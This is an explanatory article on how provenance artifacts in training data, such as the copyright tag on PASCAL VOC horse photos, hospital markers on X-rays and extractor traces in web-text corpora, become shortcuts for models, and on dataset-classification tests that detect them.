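# Provenance artifacts in training data and the shortcuts models learn from them

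## How a mark of origin becomes a predictive feature

Machine learning datasets usually pool examples from many sources, which can be websites, scanners, other datasets, people or models. The examples often keep traces of their source, such as a photographer's watermark, a hospital's marker on an X-ray, or the phrasing habits of the writer or language model that produced a response. A provenance artifact is a trace that reveals an example's source but is irrelevant to the task. When some sources supply more of one label than others do, a model can score well by recognising the source instead of doing the task. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It works on the training data but fails when the source no longer predicts the label.

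### The horse tag in PASCAL VOC

A prominent early case involves photographs of horses. PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures, tests how well a program identifies which of 20 kinds of object appear in a picture. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two programs on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses small patches of a picture into a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to it. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on other images. The comparison used average precision, which is high when a program ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The network led by about 12 points over all 20 classes and by almost 25 on sheep. On horses it led by only about one point, with 81.60% against 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

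The researchers then examined which pixels each classifier relied on. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from a classifier's output score, divides it among the pixels, and shows each pixel's share as a heatmap over the image. The network's heatmap covered the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's was almost entirely in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers looked closely and found a small copyright tag.

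A heatmap alone would be weak evidence, since Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that such maps highlight watermarks whether or not the model learned to use them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, got better evidence by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier, which had correctly rejected the original picture as a horse, now classified it as one.

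About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark. Organisers and participants had missed this for years. Test scores could not reveal the problem, because the test pictures came from the same crawl and also included tagged horses. Predicting "horse" from the tag therefore improved accuracy on both the training and test sets.

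The tag accounts for only part of the classifier's score, since only a fifth of the horse pictures carry it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps automatically by similarity, they found four strategies for identifying horses. Two relied on the tag (one for upright pictures, one for landscape), one on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other scenery of riding competitions. The same grouping exposed a fault in the deep network, which until then had seemed sound. To identify aeroplanes, it used the padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

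Failures of this sort are called "Clever Hans", after a horse that drew worldwide attention in 1904 because it seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with its hoof. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) recounts that the horse was responding to subtle signals its trainer gave unknowingly. Psychologists already used the name for reliance on spurious cues when Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to classifiers that reach correct answers this way.

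The problem persists in newer methods. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a deep anomaly detector trained to separate the PASCAL horses from ordinary pictures in ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Its heatmaps again highlighted the watermark. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, pasted random strings of characters onto 998 ImageNet pictures and checked the outputs of 20 widely used networks. Chinese characters affected the output for "carton", as earlier work had reported, and also the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Models that learn without class labels can also develop these shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and found that it treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner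 of both pictures. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the logo was on every picture.

### Three conditions for a shortcut

A mark of origin becomes a shortcut when three conditions hold together:

1. A model can read the source from the example.
2. The source goes with the label in the training data.
3. Training favours the source cue over the content.

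A mark of origin helps a model predict labels only if the model can detect the mark and the mix of labels differs between sources. Pooling X-rays from hospitals with different rates of a disease therefore creates a risk, absent when the rates are equal, that the model will learn to predict the disease from the hospital's mark.

The horse case shows why a condition about training is needed, since a readable mark that correlated with the label was not enough to make a model depend on it. The tag was readable to both programs and correlated with horses for both, but only one came to depend on it. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because the network worked from smaller pictures, in which fine detail such as lettering is harder to make out, and had already been trained on other images. Bach and colleagues attribute the network's lack of reliance on the tag partly to its greater accuracy,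 which made context less necessary.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut as a feature that a model wrongly relies on more than another feature. The evidence is the model's performance on examples where the two features conflict, such as the tagged sports car.

### When using the source is correct

For a task with two labels, Bayes' rule shows what an ideal predictor does with a source. Write *y* for the label, *c* for the content of an example and *s* for its source. Then

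$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid c,s)}{P(y=0\mid c,s)}=\log\frac{P(y=1\mid s)}{P(y=0\mid s)}+\log\frac{P(c\mid y=1,s)}{P(c\mid y=0,s)}$$

The left side is the log odds of the label given both the content and the source. The first term on the right is the log odds of the label within that source, before considering the content. The last term is the log likelihood ratio of the content, which measures how much more often that source yields such content under one label than under the other. The formula holds as long as the probabilities are nonzero.

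In one experiment, Clark and colleagues took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and laid a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The marked and unmarked pictures act as two sources. Among marked pictures, dogs outnumber cats four to one, so the first term is log 4, or about 1.39. Among unmarked pictures, it is about −1.39. Suppose the content of a marked picture is three times as likely for a cat as for a dog. The content then contributes log(1/3), or about −1.10, so the total is slightly positive, with odds of four to three for a dog.

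For pictures drawn the same way, "dog" is the best guess. About 57% of marked pictures with that content show dogs, so a model that ignored the watermark would get most of them wrong. If the watermark is instead put on half the pictures of each animal, the within-source log odds drop to zero, and only one in four marked pictures with that content shows a dog. A model that still adds 1.39 for the watermark is using a correlation from the old collection that doesn't hold in the new one.

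Clark and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the data and tested each network on all three. The scores are AUC, the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Training data | Tested with mark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with mark on half of each | Tested with no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
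| Mark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Mark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No mark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Learning the watermark raised AUC by between 0.03 and 0.04 on matching data, compared with the networks that had seen it equally on both animals, but lowered it by almost 0.1 when the mark was no longer informative. Someone choosing a model by the matching test alone would have picked the worst one for use elsewhere.

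In practice a model seldom receives the source as a separate input and has to infer it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the best possible predictor for a mixture of sources as

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{e} p(y\mid x,e)\,p(e\mid x)$$

where *x* is the whole example and *e* runs over the sources, which they call environments. Each source makes its own prediction, and the weight on that prediction is the probability that the example came from there. If the example gives its source away, nearly all the weight falls on one source, and the result is that source's own prediction. This predictor has the lowest expected loss on the original mixture. On a different mixture, or on a source that was not in it, it has no such guarantee.

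*Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) arrives at the same term by looking for the predictor that is most accurate when every group counts equally, where a group is a combination of a label and a spurious attribute. That predictor is the ordinary trained one minus the logarithm of each group's share of the data. With two labels, the subtraction removes the within-source log odds and leaves the evidence from the content.

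### Why training favours an easy cue

The formula also implies that an ideal predictor often doesn't need the source. If the content determines the label, as a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, the content term grows without limit and outweighs any within-source odds. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, start from the fact that trained models use shortcuts in these tasks anyway. Better prediction can't explain this, so the cause must be how training selects among rules that all fit the data.

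Part of the cause is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For two labels it is log(1 + e^−m), where the margin *m* is the model's score, counted as positive if it favours the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is one half when the margin is zero and less than 1% when it reaches five. So once an easy cue lets the model classify most examples by a wide margin, those examples contribute little to training, and the model has little signal from which to learn anything else. *Gradient Starvation*, named after this effect, proves for a simplified network with two linked features that strengthening the dominant one weakens the response to the other. In its demonstration, a network used both input directions to separate two classes. After a small shift of the training points made it possible to separate the classes with a straight line,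 the network ignored one of the directions. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make it use that direction again.

Puli and colleagues isolate a related cause in a model simple enough to analyse completely. Each example is a list of 300 numbers. One equals the label exactly, another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, and it reached 100% accuracy on them. Its accuracy was less than 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even though the number that equals the label was enough to classify every example correctly.

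When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges towards the max-margin solution, which is the rule with the smallest weights (in sum of squares) that still gives every example a margin of at least one. Reaching that margin takes a weight of one on the exact feature but only a tenth on the shortcut, because the shortcut's input is ten times larger. The shortcut misleads on the remaining tenth of the examples, but the model can memorise those through their noise, since each has its own random pattern across hundreds of inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that when the misleading examples are few, the noise inputs plentiful and the shortcut large enough, the max-margin rule depends more on the shortcut than on the exact feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. They also prove that if every example must have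 the same margin, instead of a margin of at least one, the only linear rule left in this setting uses the exact feature alone. That is good evidence that the preference for a max-margin rule causes the reliance on the shortcut, at least in the linear case.

A cue can be easy to learn because it is simple, not only because it is large. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. In the paper's best-known test, each image stacks a handwritten digit on a small photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half gives the answer. The networks relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs left their predictions essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. In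 synthetic data, networks preferred the simpler feature even when it was less reliable, and training ensembles of networks did not remove the preference.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies that result. It uses the same stacked images and, by treating the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as the most important features, finds networks that do use the photograph. Neural networks trained on this data therefore don't necessarily ignore the harder feature entirely.

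Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had conflated. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature, for instance because it has a large amplitude or covers many pixels. They generated data from two features, set the predictivity and availability of each, and compared trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier. The networks relied on the less predictive feature when it was sufficiently more available, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Enlarging an object in an image was enough to produce the bias in a standard vision network. A provenance artifact such as a logo or a fixed opening phrase can be highly available but a fairly poor guide to the label, so a model may rely on it over a more predictive feature.

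Linear models are safe from shortcuts only under some conditions. Hermann and colleagues found them relatively unbiased, which seems to conflict with Puli and colleagues' demonstration that a linear model can fail. Differences in the data probably explain this. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the two classes overlap and there are no noise inputs, so a linear model cannot memorise the exceptions and settles near the optimal weighting. Puli and colleagues used data with many noise inputs, where perfect separation is possible.

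For a linear model with one core feature and one spurious feature, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a compact rule for when the shortcut dominates:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With 90% agreement, the spurious feature has to be 1.25 times as strong as the core feature, and with 60% agreement, five times as strong. A weak association can still do harm if the mark is conspicuous enough. The rule comes from a deliberately simple model, and the strength of a real feature can't be reduced to a single number, so the rule works better as a guide to the trade-off than as a test to run on a dataset.

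More training data can reduce or increase a model's reliance on shortcuts. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression, and measure a rule by the length of its description plus the extra information needed to record the labels it predicts badly. With few examples, a simple, crude rule gives the shortest total. As the data grow, a more complex rule gives a shorter total if it predicts better. They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was a simple cue that often went with the label. In a second version, small watermark patterns in the last column of pixels predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but the network had to memorise a bank of patterns to use them.

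More data moved the networks from colour to shape when those two cues competed, but eventually moved them from shape to watermarks when watermarks were the rival cue. A larger bank of patterns delayed the switch to watermarks. Across configurations, the dataset size at which the networks changed features correlated at 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. The digits are artificial and the theory assumes features that separate neatly, but the experiment is still evidence against relying on a large enough dataset to stop models from using provenance artifacts. If a subtle mark improves prediction on the training mixture, a large dataset may be what causes the model to learn it.

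### Reward models and preference pairs

The same mechanics apply to the models that developers use to judge text. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label for which is better (the chosen response) and which is worse (the rejected one). A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any single response a score, and developers then use the scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the standard recipe assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training minimises

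$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen response, *y_l* the rejected one, *r* the score and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry loss. It is cross-entropy again, with the score difference as the margin, so an easy cue that separates chosen from rejected responses can starve harder ones of gradient here too.

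Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs directly, using the same loss with a different score:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The score compares the probability of a response under the model in training, π_θ, with its probability under a fixed reference model, π_ref. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps π_θ close to π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO as a way to reach the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a reward model. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), this equivalence holds only if an implicit assumption is met.

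The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so a mark that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. Most of a model's stylistic habits cancel this way when it generated both responses. But when two different models generated them, any habit that distinguishes the models can serve as a cue, and if one model's responses win most of the pairs, telling the models apart is enough to lower the loss.

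## Testing whether the source can be read from a single example

A model can use a mark of origin as a shortcut only if it can identify the source from a single example. Dataset classification tests this by replacing each example's usual label with its source and training a model to predict the source. The sources can be photo collections, hospitals, collections of web text, or the language models that wrote a set of responses.

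### The procedure

1. Take the same number of examples from each source. With *K* sources, guessing then scores 1/*K*. In an unbalanced sample, a classifier could beat that by always naming the largest source.
2. Prepare the examples as the model for the real task will receive them. A difference in file format, for instance, matters only if it leaves a trace after this preparation.
3. Split the examples into training and test sets, keeping near-duplicates together. If one patient's X-rays fall on both sides, the classifier can score well by recognising the patient.
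4. Train a small classifier to predict the source.
5. Test it on one held-out example at a time, and compare its accuracy with chance and with what people achieve.

What counts as a near-duplicate depends on the data. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, predicted camera settings from photographs, so they kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the split. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, did the same with each patient's images.

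Dack and Dai took 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four public collections, three from the United States and one from Spain, and saved them all in the same file format and size. They cropped every image to the lungs and put black squares over the top corners, where markings from the equipment most often appear. A ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million parameters, still identified the right collection 99.28% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

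Cropping the pictures would not have removed what the network was using, since it scored 98.96% on pictures that showed only the heart, lungs and nearby vessels. It also scored 93.67% on pictures only 32 pixels wide. Shuffling all the pixels in each picture, which destroys both anatomy and texture, lowered the score to 62.52%. Dack and Dai conclude that texture and pixel intensity reveal which collection a picture came from, and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. Their own results count against the second conclusion, because the network scored about 88.6% from the outlines of the organs alone.

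### From twelve benchmarks to web-scale collections

Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced the method in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* and called it "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets, including PASCAL VOC, the benchmark with the tagged horses. A linear classifier using simple summaries of each picture named the right dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising when they ran out of training pictures.

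Some datasets favoured city streets and others countryside, and some held professional photographs and others snapshots, so differences in subject could have explained the result. Torralba and Efros therefore cropped out the cars from five of the datasets and repeated the test on the crops. The classifier reached 61% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech's cars mostly faced sideways, ImageNet's were often racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of LabelMe's. Because of such differences, programs trained to find pictures of cars in one dataset did worse on others. Across six datasets, their precision score averaged 53.4% on test pictures from their own dataset and 27.5% on those from the others.

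Researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied datasets, partly in response. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on six of them:

- YFCC, from Flickr
- CC, pictures with captions from across the web
- DataComp and LAION, both from the web archive Common Crawl
- WIT, from Wikipedia
- ImageNet, from search engines

They trained a modern network with 27 million parameters on a million pictures from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 more from each.

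Liu and He tested all 20 combinations of three datasets out of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and exceeded 80% in 16 combinations. The other four all contain both DataComp and LAION, which are harder to tell apart because they draw on the same archive and filter it in similar ways. Accuracy on these four ranged from 62.8% to 72.1%, close to the 66.7% a classifier would score if it always recognised the third dataset and guessed between those two. It is therefore worth checking which sources the classifier confuses as well as its overall accuracy. With all six datasets together, the classifier reached 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

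Most of the later work uses the combination of YFCC, CC and DataComp, on which the network scored 84.7%. A version with 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, although they had unlimited time and could browse the labelled training pictures as they worked. Only two of them passed 50%, and the 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. In 2011, most of Torralba and Efros's colleagues scored above 75% on an easier task, matching groups of three highly recognisable pictures to datasets. A person's failure to see a difference between two collections is therefore very weak evidence that a network can't tell them apart.

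A classifier can distinguish a dataset from one built to replicate it. ImageNetV2 is a test set whose makers tried to repeat ImageNet's collection process exactly. After training on 8,000 pictures from each, a classifier distinguished the two with 81.8% accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

### Ruling out memorisation

A large network can memorise which dataset each training picture came from without learning what the pictures in each dataset have in common. To see what memorisation would look like, Liu and He divided pictures from YFCC at random into three "pseudo-datasets", so that there were no systematic differences between them. With 1,000 pictures in each, the network learned the training labels perfectly. With 100,000, it could no longer learn them at all. Its accuracy on held-out pictures stayed at about 33%, which is chance level, even when its training accuracy was 100%. On the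 real datasets, however, held-out accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training pictures per dataset to 84.7% with a million.

This control can miss a model that recognises individual photographers. Recognising a photographer doesn't help when their pictures are spread at random over all three pseudo-datasets, but it can help in the real task, because one person's Flickr pictures all belong to YFCC. Liu and He describe plain random sampling, with no grouping by photographer. The effect is probably small in their case, since they used only about 1% of YFCC, but it could be large for a hospital with many scans per patient. Assigning each patient or photographer to a single pseudo-source fixes this, because a score above chance then points to a faulty split.

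### Finding what gives a dataset away

High accuracy does not show which features the classifier uses. Liu and He suspected traces of file compression or colour processing, so they degraded all the pictures and retrained. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to between 75% and 81% with noise, blur or altered colours, and to 68.4% when they reduced the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

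Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, went further by isolating one kind of information at a time. For example, they converted every picture from YFCC, CC and DataComp into a map of how far away each point is, then trained a new classifier on the maps alone. For comparison, their classifier for unaltered pictures scored 82.0%, slightly below Liu and He's because they trained it for less time.

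| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Pictures rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Depth map | 73.1% |
| Broad shading only, in grey | 70.4% |
| Map of what each region shows (wall, sky and so on) | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| A sentence describing the picture | 63.8% |
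| Boxes with the names of objects | 61.9% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Each score shows how well the source can be identified from one kind of information alone. The kinds overlap, so the scores are not separate shares of the 82.0%. Adding object boxes to outlines did not improve on outlines alone, but adding them to shuffled pixels gave 68.9%, well above the score for either boxes or shuffled pixels alone.

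Texture is a strong clue to the source. When Zeng and colleagues cut the pictures into 16-by-16-pixel patches and rearranged them, accuracy hardly fell, so the classifier did not need the overall layout. Colour alone also provides some information, since YFCC's pictures are darker than the others. The captions show that the subjects differ too, with many outdoor scenes and groups of people in YFCC and many products on plain backgrounds in DataComp.

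The method has a weakness, because other trained models produced the depth maps, outlines and captions, and their output may depend on how sharp or compressed a picture is. Some low-level traces could therefore survive a conversion meant to remove them. Captions are the safest of these tests, because a trace would have to change the words to survive.

### Testing a patch with no content

An easier check is to train a network only on a part of the picture that should be useless for the task. Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets*, cut a 20 by 20 pixel square from the background of every picture in a dataset and trained networks on the squares alone. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) recount the results in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*. In Yale Faces B, a face recognition benchmark, the square came from the top left corner and contained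 no part of the face, yet a network identified the person about 87.8% of the time, against 3.57% for guessing. In Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, networks trained on corner squares reached 30.75% accuracy, against 12.5% for guessing.

Unlike in dataset classification, the network in this test predicts the task's own label, so a good score shows both that the background contains a readable mark and that the mark correlates with the label. The background probably identified the person because each person's photographs came from the same session, which could be recognized from lighting or camera noise. Erukude and colleagues found a much weaker effect in Imagenette, which has ten classes of web photographs from many photographers. Classification from its corner squares was about 17% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing, and some of that accuracy may come from legitimate context such as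 sky or grass.

The test needs an empty region, which many pictures lack. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) extends the test to thirteen biomedical datasets, using squares from the four corners and the centre, but a square from the centre of a skin or tissue picture is unlikely to be free of medical content.

For pictures with no blank background, Erukude and colleagues propose filtering the whole picture and retraining the model. Filters that weaken the visible content should lower accuracy, so steady or rising accuracy would suggest that the model relies on background traces. The evidence for this is thin. In their main example of a rise, accuracy on a set of 165 face photographs went from 70% to 80%, but only 15% of the photographs were held out for testing, so the difference is two or three pictures.

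### Whether accuracy measures a difference in content

Liu and He, and later Zeng and colleagues, took high accuracy as evidence that the datasets differ in what their pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that most of this accuracy comes from picture size. The datasets contain pictures of different sizes, which are all resized, usually to 224 by 224 pixels, before a network processes them. Shrinking a large picture discards detail, while enlarging a small one adds smooth transitions between the original pixels. Both leave traces of the original size, which the blurring and colour changes that Liu and He tried do not necessarily remove.

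Their clearest evidence comes from computer-generated textures. They trained three networks to tell apart images from YFCC, CC and DataComp, with accuracies between 84% and 87%, and then tested them on the textures. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 pixels wide, a size typical of CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% of them to CC. Size clearly influences the prediction when an image has no other clues to its source, but this test doesn't measure how much size contributes on real photographs.

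Two further experiments address that, with less success. Shrinking every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 lowered accuracy to between 68% and 72%. But shrinking also removes real detail, and Liu and He still got 78.4% from pictures reduced to 64 pixels, using a hundred times as much training data. In the other experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each picture, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%, more than networks trained on the pictures themselves. The difference depends on the original size, as they intended, but it also contains the edges of objects, so it still includes some of the picture's content.

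Their alternative measure avoids training on dataset labels. It starts from DINOv2, a vision model that learned without labels to give similar descriptions to different crops and colourings of the same picture. The method condenses DINOv2's description of each picture to 20 numbers, sorts the pictures into as many clusters as there are datasets, and matches clusters to datasets in whichever way gives the best score:

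$$\text{Acc}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(c_i=\pi(\hat c_i)\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of pictures, *c_i* the dataset that picture *i* came from, *ĉ_i* its cluster, and π a one-to-one matching of clusters to datasets. The indicator **1** equals one when π matches the picture's cluster to its dataset and zero otherwise. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten kinds of object, the same method recovered the categories with 81.8% accuracy, so it can find groups that clearly differ in content.

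Saleknia and Sabokrou compared clustering with two classifiers built on the same DINOv2 model. One was a linear classifier on the model's unchanged output, and for the other they also retrained the model's last stage. As a check, they enlarged DataComp pictures with a program that sharpens detail and tested whether each method could separate the enlarged copies from the originals. The two sets have the same content, so a measure of content should score 50%.

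| Method | YFCC, CC, DataComp | The same with WIT and LAION | Originals and enlarged copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.33% | 20.00% | 50.00% |
| Clustering | 46.95% | 31.47% | 50.01% |
| Linear classifier | 66.91% | 48.89% | 76.61% |
| Partly retrained model | 85.67% | 70.36% | 95.36% |

Clustering passes the check, but both classifiers fail it. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude from this and from the low clustering scores on the real datasets that differences in content are far smaller than earlier work suggested. They do find some differences among the correctly clustered pictures, where CC's mostly show people, clothing and interiors, DataComp's show products and graphics, and YFCC's show landscapes, streets and vehicles. They also argue that removing picture size as a cue would not fix the supervised test, because a classifier trained on dataset labels will use whatever other trace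 remains.

The criticism of the supervised test is sound, but clustering understates the differences between datasets. It groups pictures by their most prominent differences, so it can miss one that is consistent but minor. The captions of Zeng and colleagues are good evidence that this happens. Written descriptions contain no resizing traces, yet a classifier given only descriptions identified the dataset 64% to 66% of the time, compared with 47% for clustering. So the datasets differ considerably in content, and low-level traces probably account for much of the remaining gap to 82%.

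The choice of DINOv2 has some independent support. Ramos and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of 47 unmodified vision models to predict how much a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized. Models trained to match pictures with text retained these traces most strongly, and the best exceeded 80% on all three. Models trained without labels, the family that includes DINOv2, generally retained least. But the traces are still there, since the linear classifier reached 76.61%. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that their measure depends on a suitable vision model, which medical imaging may lack.

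A trace of resizing is irrelevant to almost any task, but a model can exploit it as easily as a difference in subject matter, so both carry the same risk of shortcuts. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because correcting for resizing requires different processing, while correcting for subject matter requires different pictures.

### Reading the result

A score near chance is weak evidence that the source is unreadable. The score may rise with more training data. Liu and He's network, trained without randomly altering the pictures, scored 43.2% with 10,000 pictures per dataset and 76.8% with a million. The overall score can also be low when a mark is rare but completely reliable. Suppose a fifth of one source's pictures carry a watermark and none of the other source's do. A classifier that can read only the watermark scores 60%, yet it is right about every marked picture. It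 helps to look at the examples the classifier places most confidently, as Torralba and Efros did.

If a model scores well above chance on a clean split, it can identify the source from a single example. The test doesn't use the task's labels, so it doesn't show whether the source predicts them. Dack and Dai's score of 99.28% would be the same whether or not pneumonia was equally common in all four collections.

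## Web text: marks left by extraction and filtering

Liu and He's picture collections came mostly from different websites, which explains some of their differences. Most large text datasets for language models start from snapshots of the same web archive, Common Crawl. Researchers turn the snapshots into text for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). They follow similar steps but use different tools and rules, and a classifier can tell the resulting datasets apart.

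### From a crawled page to training text

A crawled page is HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. An extractor keeps the main text and drops menus, hidden elements and styling. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner et al., 2026) compared three common extractors on the same pages. JusText generally removed tables and often left out code. Resiliparse kept tables and separated the columns with spaces. Trafilatura converted tables to Markdown, which marks formatting with ordinary characters, but sometimes lost the contents of cells. It also merged lines of code and dropped their indentation.

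The extractor also affects which pages enter the dataset, because later steps work on the extracted text. When the researchers applied the same filters to the output of all three extractors, only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor.

Rule-based filters come next. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists the rules behind C4, a dataset built from the April 2019 snapshot. C4 keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark and have at least three words, which removes most headings, list items and table rows. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) attributes more of C4's lost markup to the punctuation rule than to any other step. Markup is now returning to training data because developers increasingly extract PDF text with vision-language models, which reproduce a document's structure.

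Deduplication removes repeated pages but leaves no mark on the remaining ones, unless it also cuts repeated paragraphs out of them. Some teams also score every page with a learned filter and keep the highest-scoring pages, which changes the mix of subjects and styles.

The clearest mark in DCLM-Baseline, a 2024 dataset, comes from its extractor, resiliparse. Li, Fang and colleagues chose it because it ran eight times as fast as trafilatura and led to similar model performance (*DataComp-LM*, 2024). Resiliparse very often puts a blank line between sentences (Mansour and Heckel, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, 2024). The blank lines are irrelevant to a page's subject or quality, but they help to identify the dataset. Mansour and Heckel's classifier distinguished DCLM-Baseline from each of six other datasets with 97% to 99%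 accuracy. The blank lines are probably not the only reason, since DCLM-Baseline also has its own learned filter.

| Dataset | Extractor | Learned quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Common Crawl's own | None |
| FineWeb | Trafilatura | None |
| RefinedWeb | Trafilatura | None |
| DolmaCC | Common Crawl's own | Similarity to Wikipedia |
| RedPajama-V2 | Common Crawl's own | Similarity to Wikipedia |
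| DCLM-Baseline | Resiliparse | Similarity to instruction data and popular explanations |
| FineWeb-Edu | Trafilatura | Educational value |

### Telling the datasets apart

Mansour and Heckel applied dataset classification to these seven datasets. They trained a language model with 160 million parameters to identify which dataset a text came from, using 160 million tokens from each dataset, and tested it on 8,192 unseen texts per dataset. On C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which went through the most similar processing, it reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On the first five datasets in the table, it reached 60.7%, compared with 20% for guessing.

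C4 and DolmaCC were the hardest pair to separate, with 69.4% accuracy. Both use Common Crawl's extracted text, and according to *Dolma* (2024), DolmaCC adopted C4's punctuation rule, applying it to paragraphs. RedPajama-V2 starts from the same kind of extracted text, yet the classifier separated it from C4 with 95.6% accuracy, so a shared extractor does not make two datasets alike. The punctuation rule is a likely cause of the difference, though the datasets also differ in the years they cover and in their other filters.

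Classifiers can identify the source more accurately than these scores suggest. A classifier built on a Llama model with eight billion parameters reached 82% accuracy on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, while the smaller classifier reached 73% with the same amount of training text. Combining several texts from one dataset into a passage of 2,048 tokens raised the smaller classifier's accuracy to 95.2%. A source can therefore be identified much more reliably from a batch of its documents than from a single one.

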